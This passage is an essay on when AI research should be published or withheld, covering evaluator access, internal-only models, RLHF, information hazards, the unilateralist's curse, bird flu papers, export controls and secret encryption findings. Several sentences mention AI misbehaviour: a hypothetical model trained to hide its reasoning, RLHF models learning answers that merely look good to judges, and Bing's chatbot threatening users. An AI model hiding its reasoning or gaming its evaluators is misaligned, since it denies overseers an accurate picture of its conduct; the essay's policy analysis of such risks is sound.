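In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies offered to let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by Hinton, that set conditions for that access.

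In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would take its secrets to another. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and stopping anyone from working inside two laboratories at once.

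In replies reported by Stan, Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and evaluators can say so when the cuts are large. One of the sources thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on from strict control by 8 October.

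Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that they can overlap with information people need to judge a model's risks. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training step makes a model hide its reasoning. Readers need to know about the step to judge the danger, but competitors would also like to know about it. OpenAI's practice at least lets readers know that something important is missing. Anthropic's right to approve reports is more worrying, because a company with that right could block a damaging report without outsiders finding out.

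Companies also largely choose who examines them. Anthropic named Faculty, a firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it, though Anthropic said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company also declined to have a leading British institute test its latest model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) argues that access alone doesn't make the results useful.

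Publication avoids most of these problems. Anyone, including people the authors would never have given private access, can criticise a published paper without signing a contract or asking permission. This is the best reply to the objection that private access is enough.

### Sharing power and losing time

Secrecy can also give a few companies too much power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known supporters of openness, argues that proprietary systems controlling what people read and see are more dangerous in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones (quoted by CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy research centre). Much earlier, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described many people as justifiably afraid of leaving a small group to create human-level AI and choose its values.

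Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data. Publishing methods could therefore favour governments and companies that are already rich. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer helped developers with the most chips, which supports this worry. Publishing could also let a small group overtake everyone, if only one clever idea is missing and the group adds it to published work. Releasing open weights spreads power more reliably than publishing a method, since it saves people the cost of training.

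Bostrom's main concern about openness is that it reduces the leading developer's lead. A laboratory eight months ahead of its nearest rival could stop improving its system for the six months needed to make it safe and still be two months ahead. If publishing its methods had cut the lead to two months, the same pause would leave it four months behind, possibly behind a developer who had skipped the safety work. Competition also makes it harder to use safety measures that slow the system down. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large lead could use without falling behind.

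This is a serious objection to sharing the most advanced methods, but it depends on the leader using its extra time for safety and being more careful than the laboratories trailing it. A leader could just as easily use the time to extend its lead or earn more money. The objection also depends on the lead coming from secret methods, because publishing them makes little difference if rivals lack the chips to use them.

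Bostrom also notes that the objection is weaker when advanced AI is still far off, because rivals would learn the methods in time anyway. A laboratory could therefore publish freely at first and stop later, so its early openness does not guarantee that it will share power when sharing matters most. OpenAI's founders presented openness as a way to prevent a few people from controlling AI, and the company withheld the details of GPT-4 less than eight years later.

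Governments can also limit private power without making companies publish their methods. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, warns in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have unprecedented power, but he links the danger to a lack of regulation. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, he called for urgent international cooperation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). Such cooperation seems a better answer than publication for a model that could do great damage in anyone's hands, although it relies on governments that may want the power for themselves.

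### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, call such hidden development a serious threat to society. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a longer report, predicts that strong economic and strategic incentives will increase the number of systems that developers never release. It also notes a significant lack of information about how companies use these systems, which makes the danger hard to measure.

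The law offers limited help because most current duties apply when a company releases a system, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains. A company that never releases one may therefore have to disclose very little. Yet an internal system may be able to run other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs that affect later models. Checking its answers or auditing it once a year would not reveal all the risks of combining these abilities.

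By November 2026, people at the leading companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some thought the companies should keep future models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders access to their abilities through scientific or business products. Others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

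OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Unreleased models were recently behind some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

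Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it directly, but it also means only the company benefits from the model's most advanced abilities and can study its faults. If the model helps build its successor, the gap between insiders and everyone else could keep growing.

Bostrom distinguishes openness about science and code from openness about a developer's capabilities, plans and goals. A company could disclose what an internal model can do, who uses it and what went wrong in tests, without explaining how to build one. Such disclosure would let governments and the public prepare. It could also encourage rivals to catch up, as Bostrom recognises, but they would learn much less from it than from the method.

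### Safety research that improves products

Bostrom thinks developers should clearly share their safety techniques, provided this doesn't reveal too much about other parts of their work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it can be to meet that condition.

RLHF trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. First, people compare pairs of the model's answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that fits their choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The language model then generates answers and learns to produce ones with higher scores.

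Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 because he hoped it would lead to better ways of making AI do what people want. The first paper came out that year, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends the work by arguing that researchers need to build basic safety methods before they can learn how those methods fail. A model trained with RLHF might, for example, learn to give answers that only look good to the people judging them. Researchers can study that problem much better in a real model than on paper, and several more ambitious safety methods use the same techniques.

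One objection is that RLHF also makes AI more useful and profitable, so it could bring dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano thought RLHF mattered much less than the free, convenient chat window, which made many people notice progress that had already happened.

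Christiano and Habryka also estimated how much sooner human-level AI would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. For his own work on RLHF and early language models, Christiano guessed a few days. These are rough guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work, but they show that the two disagreed mostly about the size of the effect. A real advance in safety would easily justify human-level AI arriving a few days sooner, but it might not justify several months.

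In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot, it began insulting and threatening users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, RLHF made the difference between a product companies could sell and one they couldn't. Other commenters suspected that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. Nobody in the discussion knew exactly how Microsoft had trained it, so the case supports Habryka's view only weakly.

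Christiano also said that others would have developed RLHF sooner or later. One commenter replied that, in that case, his work had made no difference to safety either. Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He applied this acceleration view of responsibility to harms as well as benefits, accepting that the work did some harm and weighing that against the good it did. Habryka recalled that people who defended work on RLHF had earlier told him that it probably wouldn't happen without them, and that it would do little to make AI easier to sell. He thought Christiano had also played down the commercial effect, though he wasn't sure he remembered correctly. Anyone who had argued that the work wouldn't happen without them could hardly excuse it later by saying that somebody else would have done it.

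Christiano also thought that people would underestimate AI for longer if the method were held back, and that progress would be more sudden when they found out what AI could do. Another commenter objected that it would be better if everybody then agreed not to rush. It would, but researchers can't count on such an agreement.

Most of the discussion of RLHF was about developing it, but publishing it probably increased its effects on both safety research and commercial use. Researchers outside OpenAI could study the method and look for its flaws, and other companies could use it in their products. The argument that safety researchers need current methods is therefore strongest for results that reveal a flaw or help test for one. It is weaker for a safety method that also makes a model much easier to sell, although that method may still be worth publishing.

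### The cost of waiting

It is much easier to identify people harmed by a published method, such as a teacher who loses her savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice, than people who are worse off because somebody withheld one. A patient who would have had a better treatment if a paper had come out sooner will probably never know it. That loss should count for as much as an equal loss from misuse.

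Bostrom gives the example of road accidents, which killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year when he wrote. If AI-driven vehicles could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each week's delay would mean about 11,500 more deaths, and each hour's delay nearly 70. A single paper rarely brings a whole industry forward by a week, but many researchers build on an important paper, and the small delays from withholding it add up.

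A company can keep a method secret and still let others benefit from it, for example by letting hospitals use a model over the internet. But the hospitals must then pay what the company charges and depend on it to continue the service. If the method is published, others can offer cheaper versions or adapt it to illnesses that the company ignores.

A rule that made companies publish everything could also slow progress by reducing the profit they expect from new ideas. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter have argued that temporary monopolies encourage invention. Bostrom doesn't think anyone can say in general whether such a rule would help or hinder progress. He is more optimistic about a single laboratory choosing to be more open, since that doesn't take away other companies' rewards for inventing.

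Speed is also less valuable if it makes a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today have a strong reason to want powerful AI soon, if it could greatly extend lives. But even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, at most about 1% of the people alive today would die because of a year's delay. If the delay lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than one percentage point, it would, on average, save more of them than would die because of it. People who give future generations equal weight should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

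This reasoning seldom justifies withholding a single paper, though it can justify slowing the whole field. Most papers have no measurable effect on the chance of a global catastrophe, and Bostrom expects a little more openness to affect the speed of AI progress only modestly. For ordinary research with clear uses and no obvious route to serious harm, the benefits lost by waiting are a good reason to publish promptly.

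### Trade secrets and ambition

Companies that withhold their methods for safety also keep them from competitors. Sutskever told Vincent in 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for OpenAI's secrecy, though he expected that to change. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". Fear of lawsuits may have been another motive, since Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that its training data included no pirated material.

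Almost from the start, Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open. In a January 2016 email to Elon Musk, which OpenAI published in 2024, he wrote that it would make sense to share less as the company got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped recruitment. A company can have selfish reasons for openness as well as secrecy.

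Commercial pressure can also push companies back towards openness. On 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's open model unsettled the industry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, contrary to its co-founder Sutskever's prediction that everybody would soon reject open-sourcing.

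Mixed motives don't make a safety argument wrong, but they are a reason to check whether it fits what the company withholds. GPT-4's parameter count, for example, would have helped a competitor but hardly a fraudster. Withholding it could still be justified on safety grounds if the danger is a careless competitor, as in Bostrom's argument about races, but then the company should be able to show that it uses its lead to be careful. It should also be willing to disclose risks that embarrass it but wouldn't help anyone copy its models. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, recommends looking at lobbying as well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

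Authors also have mixed motives, since publishing helps their careers. Bostrom thinks this probably matters most to talented young people who still have to make their names. They may sincerely describe publication as a duty to science while mainly wanting the credit. Ambition has produced a great deal of useful work, but it doesn't make a dangerous method safer to share.

The physicists who withheld papers in 1940 were promised later publication with the original date. A similar offer today would help to separate the two motives. An author who cares mostly about credit should be fairly content with it. One who still objects may be worried about the people who would benefit from the method in the meantime, and could be asked to name them. A doctoral student might also object because a paper nobody can read for two years is not much help in finding a job.

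## Who decides what is withheld, and by what rule

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, prepared an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Only a few governments knew the mechanism, and each kept it secret. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the magazine's staff pieced it together because they thought secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The US government persuaded a court to block the article. After a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped its case and the magazine published the article.

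A result stays secret only if everyone who has it withholds it, and publishing it can't be undone. If each person decides alone, the decision falls to whoever worries least about the harm.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Of the many kinds he describes, three matter most for publishing research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. People who want to do harm have so many methods to choose from that an expert who names the most promising one saves them a long search.

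These hazards need different precautions. A laboratory can address a data hazard by leaving the code or the weights out of a publication. That doesn't help with an idea hazard if the main finding is that an approach works. Attention hazards are especially hard for reviewers to handle, because attackers could use a public list of topics too dangerous to publish to decide what to study.

Secrecy can attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. When American papers on fission stopped appearing, Soviet physicists correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

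Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious the harms from information hazards are, or weigh them against the information's benefits. Calling a paper an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to withhold it, since most useful research carries some such risk.

### Why the most optimistic group decides

Suppose ten groups have the same result, and all want to do what is best for everyone. Publishing the result would do more harm than good, but each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

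Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They adapted the name from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. If each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

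| Groups with the result | Chance of publication if each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |

Ten groups are therefore only as safe as one if each of the ten is about ten times as reliable. A group can err without a bad motive, though ambition and commercial pressure probably make errors more likely.

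The curse also gives some support to the excuse that somebody else would have published. A group that publishes by mistake can truthfully say there was a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine would have done the same. But any of the ten could make that excuse, which is a good reason to look for a rule that covers them all.

### Sharing, voting and deferring

The groups could compare their evidence before anyone publishes. This is the best remedy where it works, but the groups may not know of each other, and well-informed people can still disagree. If the result is hazardous, sharing it with more people also creates some of the risk they are trying to avoid.

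A group can correct for the curse on its own. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning suggests that they overestimated it. A group that wants to publish should likewise ask what it would suggest about its own estimate if no other group wanted to. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and both its true value and the errors in each group's estimate have a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should publish if its estimate is above zero. If there are two groups, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1.

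*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects naive decision-makers, not everyone who can act alone. That is true, but to avoid it a laboratory would need to know roughly how many others have the result and how reliable their judgement is, and it seldom knows either.

The third remedy is to defer to the group. Members can still believe that publication is right, as long as they don't act on that belief unilaterally. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards publishing, although that person could still be wrong. More sensibly, members could follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they can't vote, each could publish only if they think most of the others would vote in favour.

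If the ten groups in the example decide by majority vote, a mistaken publication requires six or more of them to make the same mistake independently, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6,800. A much weaker rule, which lets a group publish only when at least one other agrees, still reduces the chance of a mistaken publication from 65% to 26%.

In 1974 a large group of American scientists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

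Deciding who should have a vote is harder. The simplest answer is everyone able to publish the result, but this leaves out researchers who gave up the work because they thought it too dangerous, so the remaining voters lean towards publishing. It also leaves out the people whom misuse would harm. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether to include everyone affected and whether to exclude anyone who won't accept the outcome, but they don't settle either question.

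### When the majority is wrong

Deference could also have stopped people we now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures.

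*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that dissenters already face lawsuits, lost funding and the disapproval of their friends, and that a general principle of conformity would add to this pressure, which is already too strong in most fields. The post recommends arguing instead about the specific harm a publication might do.

The arithmetic partly supports the objection. The figure of 1 in 6,800 holds only if the ten judgements are independent. If all ten groups rely on the same expert, who is wrong 10% of the time, the vote will also be wrong 10% of the time, and it will only make the mistake look more authoritative. Requiring everyone's consent would often block beneficial publications. If each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a publication dangerous, at least one will veto it 65% of the time.

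In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He would apply the principle mainly where institutions are weak: to small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would fit all three descriptions.

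For most papers, a mistaken decision to publish does little damage, and a committee would mainly cause delay. Deferring to a committee seems right only when a result could do great harm, because researchers can still publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. To avoid entrenching a shared mistake, reviewers should record their judgements separately before discussing them, and somebody should be able to reopen the case.

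### What laboratories decide for themselves

AI companies mostly decide alone what to withhold. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Ten months later, it announced the staged release of GPT-2. The prediction was accurate but didn't include a rule for deciding what to withhold, and OpenAI later gave competition as the main reason for its secrecy about GPT-4.

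Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, in which the company releases one system after another so that society can adapt to each. He also wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to settle key decisions about AI. He doesn't mention publishing research, and OpenAI still largely decides for itself what to publish.

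Anthropic has a clearer rule. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at any task, and the company generally doesn't publish it because it doesn't want to speed up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to make systems more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work. The company also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

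The middle category is the difficult one, because it includes methods as profitable as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic and Christiano both defend that method as a foundation for later safety work. But the categories sort research mainly by purpose, while the effect of publishing depends on what readers can do with the research. A company that wanted to publish a profitable method could often find a safety purpose for it.

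OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to disclose more about their progress, though not their methods. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model on 22 November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. Laboratories had treated it as one of their most sensitive secrets. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on a shared limit until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

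Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures since the first Claude model, including those for three unreleased models. The newest was much more capable than anything the company sold. These disclosures create a mild idea hazard, but laboratories can hardly agree to slow down if none can tell how far the others have progressed.

### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

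MIRI, the AI safety organisation that commissioned Grace's study of Szilard, went further than either company. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that the organisation's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to worries about openness that the outlet had seen so far.

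MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to make powerful AI safe. It said it adopted the policy because it couldn't predict which insights would also make AI more powerful. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make calculations faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but helped researchers discover methods that can. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside.

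It expected this to make recruiting researchers and raising money harder, and to reduce feedback from colleagues elsewhere. It also thought others might waste time rediscovering its results.

In December 2020, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI later said that it shifted its strategy in 2023 to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its Technical Governance Team now publishes openly, including posts in August and September 2026 on subjects such as verifying how countries use their computing power.

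This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since the problem was extremely hard. But outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished work was dangerous, useful or neither, so they can't learn much from the experiment about when to withhold research. A laboratory that withholds research for safety could help by letting a few outsiders read it in confidence and report whether the secrecy was justified.

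### What conferences and professional bodies can do

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations, published six recommendations in 2021 for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Among other things, it asks leaders to consider a project's consequences earlier and to praise researchers who identify harmful ones, and it asks conferences to make thinking about consequences part of peer review.

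The organisation also describes options between publishing everything and nothing. Researchers can announce a release date in advance, wait until another group is about to publish, or set a date for reconsidering the decision. They can share the work with people who ask for access, though someone then has to verify their identities. Warning the right people before publishing, as in computer security, is harder for a weakness that no company is responsible for, such as people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video.

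None of this binds anyone. The Partnership on AI lists ways one group's caution can fail. A rival may launch a similar system during the delay. A conference may reject a paper because its authors withheld their data. A talented young researcher may prefer an employer that doesn't review publications. A company may also call its trade secrets a safety measure. A common rule would help with the first three problems, but the last requires someone independent to check the company's reasons.

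In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. Carolyn Ashurst and three colleagues collected and analysed the statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. By then the conference had replaced the requirement with a checklist on which authors state whether they have discussed possible harms. They may answer no if they explain why.

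There is no clear evidence that either version changes what people publish. Analysing the statements can show what authors were willing to write, but not what they would have released without the rule. Happe and Cito's review of hacking agents gives some reason for pessimism, since most authors recognised that their work was dual use but few reported doing anything specific about it. Impact statements may still be useful training for researchers who have never considered misuse.

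Conferences also act too late to keep a method secret. AI researchers usually post a preprint before or during review, so rejecting a dangerous paper denies them some prestige but leaves the paper online. Breit's committee could withhold papers in 1940 because physicists published through a few journals. Reviewers today would have to see the work before the preprint appeared to have a similar effect, which is only realistic inside the laboratory or through the work's funder.

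### The bird flu papers

Governments have more power than conferences, but they have also struggled to withhold part of a paper. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

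The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain the data hazard. It could do little about the idea hazard, because Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta.

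But scientists who monitor flu in poultry needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. The journals were willing to consider redaction if the government found a way to give these scientists the full papers, but no system for doing so existed. Export rules made it harder to set one up because many of the scientists worked abroad. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mainly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

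The board met again in March to review the revised papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died of it. The board had also heard more about how the findings could help with monitoring, and the government had just adopted a policy for reviewing such research earlier. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

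The board had new information when it reversed its first recommendation, so the reversal doesn't prove that recommendation was wrong. It does show that a government can't redact a paper responsibly unless it has already decided who will receive the missing part. The review came after the teams had done the experiments and announced one of the results. Armstrong criticises the flu researchers for relying on internal reviews and reviewers with similar priorities, which may work for ordinary safety problems but not for a small risk of a pandemic.

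Authorities also had different rules. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, and he applied for one under protest. If only one of these governments had objected, the other team's paper could still have appeared. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each country follows its own law, the countries face the unilateralist's curse among themselves, and the most permissive country determines the outcome.

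### Why export law favours full publication

Export laws cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even if both people are in the United States. But the rules generally exempt published information and basic research that its authors intend to publish.

The exemption makes sense because a government gains little by restricting what anyone can already read, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop people from publishing. But the exemption can create a way around the law. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software but not of printed books. MIT Press therefore published the source code of PGP, a program for encrypting email, as a book in 1995. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version and rebuilt the software.

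A researcher may need a licence to send a dangerous method to three trusted colleagues abroad, yet may need none to post it publicly. This gives researchers an odd incentive to publish in full, because the law makes careful sharing more trouble, as the bird flu case also showed.

The United States nearly applied this distinction to AI models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it exempted open weights. The next administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Such a threshold can miss capable models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable at the time, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run (as 机器之心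 reported).

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, and it doesn't cover access to a model through a website, app or API.

If the final version keeps these terms, Chinese developers will be able to reach foreign users easily by publishing the technology or by selling access to it on their own computers. Transferring a restricted model privately to a foreign partner will be harder. Developers could also avoid later restrictions by publishing before they take effect. The incentive to publish is weaker than under American law, because an open-source release of something new may still need a licence. Governments could reduce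 it further by making it just as easy to get a licence to share dangerous work with vetted safety researchers.

### Using a system without receiving it

Toby Shevlane named the second of these routes in *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access means letting people use an AI system under controlled conditions without giving them the system itself, as companies do when they offer a model through an API. The developer can give different users different levels of access. An ordinary customer might only be allowed to ask questions, while a vetted researcher might be allowed to run the model without some of its safeguards or examine its internal calculations.

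The main advantage of releasing a model through an API is that the developer can reverse the decision. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible actions. A laboratory that wrongly judges a model safe can still withdraw it from an API, but it can't recall open weights.

The protection is far from complete, because customers can train another model on the answers they receive, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, and thieves may steal the weights. Vetting researchers' applications is also slow, and companies have a reason to refuse their harshest critics. An independent body could decide on the applications instead.

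Structured access works much better for models than for methods. A customer can use a voice-cloning model without learning how its developer trained it, but a researcher can't build on a mathematical technique without seeing it. People can sometimes at least prove they have a dangerous method without revealing it, for example by decrypting a message that nobody else can read.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

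OpenAI and Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reports that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the findings to the US government and have worked with officials on what to disclose. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the research and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

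The news was itself an information hazard. Earlier that week the government had urged companies and agencies to adopt newer encryption immediately, which sent the price of Bitcoin down sharply. Specialists soon guessed that the findings concerned P-256, a widely used technique that helps browsers check a website's identity and encrypt their connection to it. The companies haven't confirmed this, but anyone with a strong AI model now has a good reason to examine P-256.

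The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues for disclosure so that independent experts can analyse the problem. He expects others to reproduce the findings soon with AI systems without such restrictions, and thinks somebody may already have. Nick Sullivan, who worked on encryption at Apple and Cloudflare, also sees signs that others could reproduce them, but thinks a temporary delay gives defenders time to prepare.

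Sullivan has the better case about the method. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to move their systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and local governments will surely need longer. Delaying publication by even a few months would help some of them. The newer encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, so publishing the method could still do harm after most organisations have switched.

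Schneier's argument is stronger when applied to disclosing which techniques are affected. Attackers can act on the rumour about P-256, but a hospital needs to know whether it is true to decide which systems to replace first. The companies could confirm which techniques are affected, withhold the method, and set a date for independent cryptographers to review whether the method should stay secret.

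## Where the comparison with Oppenheimer holds and where it misleads

OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their encryption research secret and consulting the American government about what to disclose. This is a little like Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's staff worked in secret for the army. But people have long compared AI researchers who publish openly to Oppenheimer too. They usually rely on a few of his best-known remarks, which had a narrower meaning when he made them.

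### What Oppenheimer did

Oppenheimer was a theoretical physicist at Berkeley when General Groves chose him in 1942 to run a new weapons laboratory, which opened the following spring at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Its staff designed the bombs, while much larger plants elsewhere made the uranium-235 and plutonium. The staff tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month.

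He also had a part in how the government used the bomb. That June he and three other physicists advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Nine years later, a government board questioned him about his loyalty. In the historian Richard Polenberg's abridged transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), Oppenheimer agrees that he helped select the target. He says he gave the Secretary of War the scientists' arguments for and against dropping the bomb, but did not endorse the arguments against. When the board's lawyer asked whether he had moral scruples about the dead and injured of Hiroshima, he replied, "Terrible ones." He also said, "I did my job which was the job I was supposed to do."

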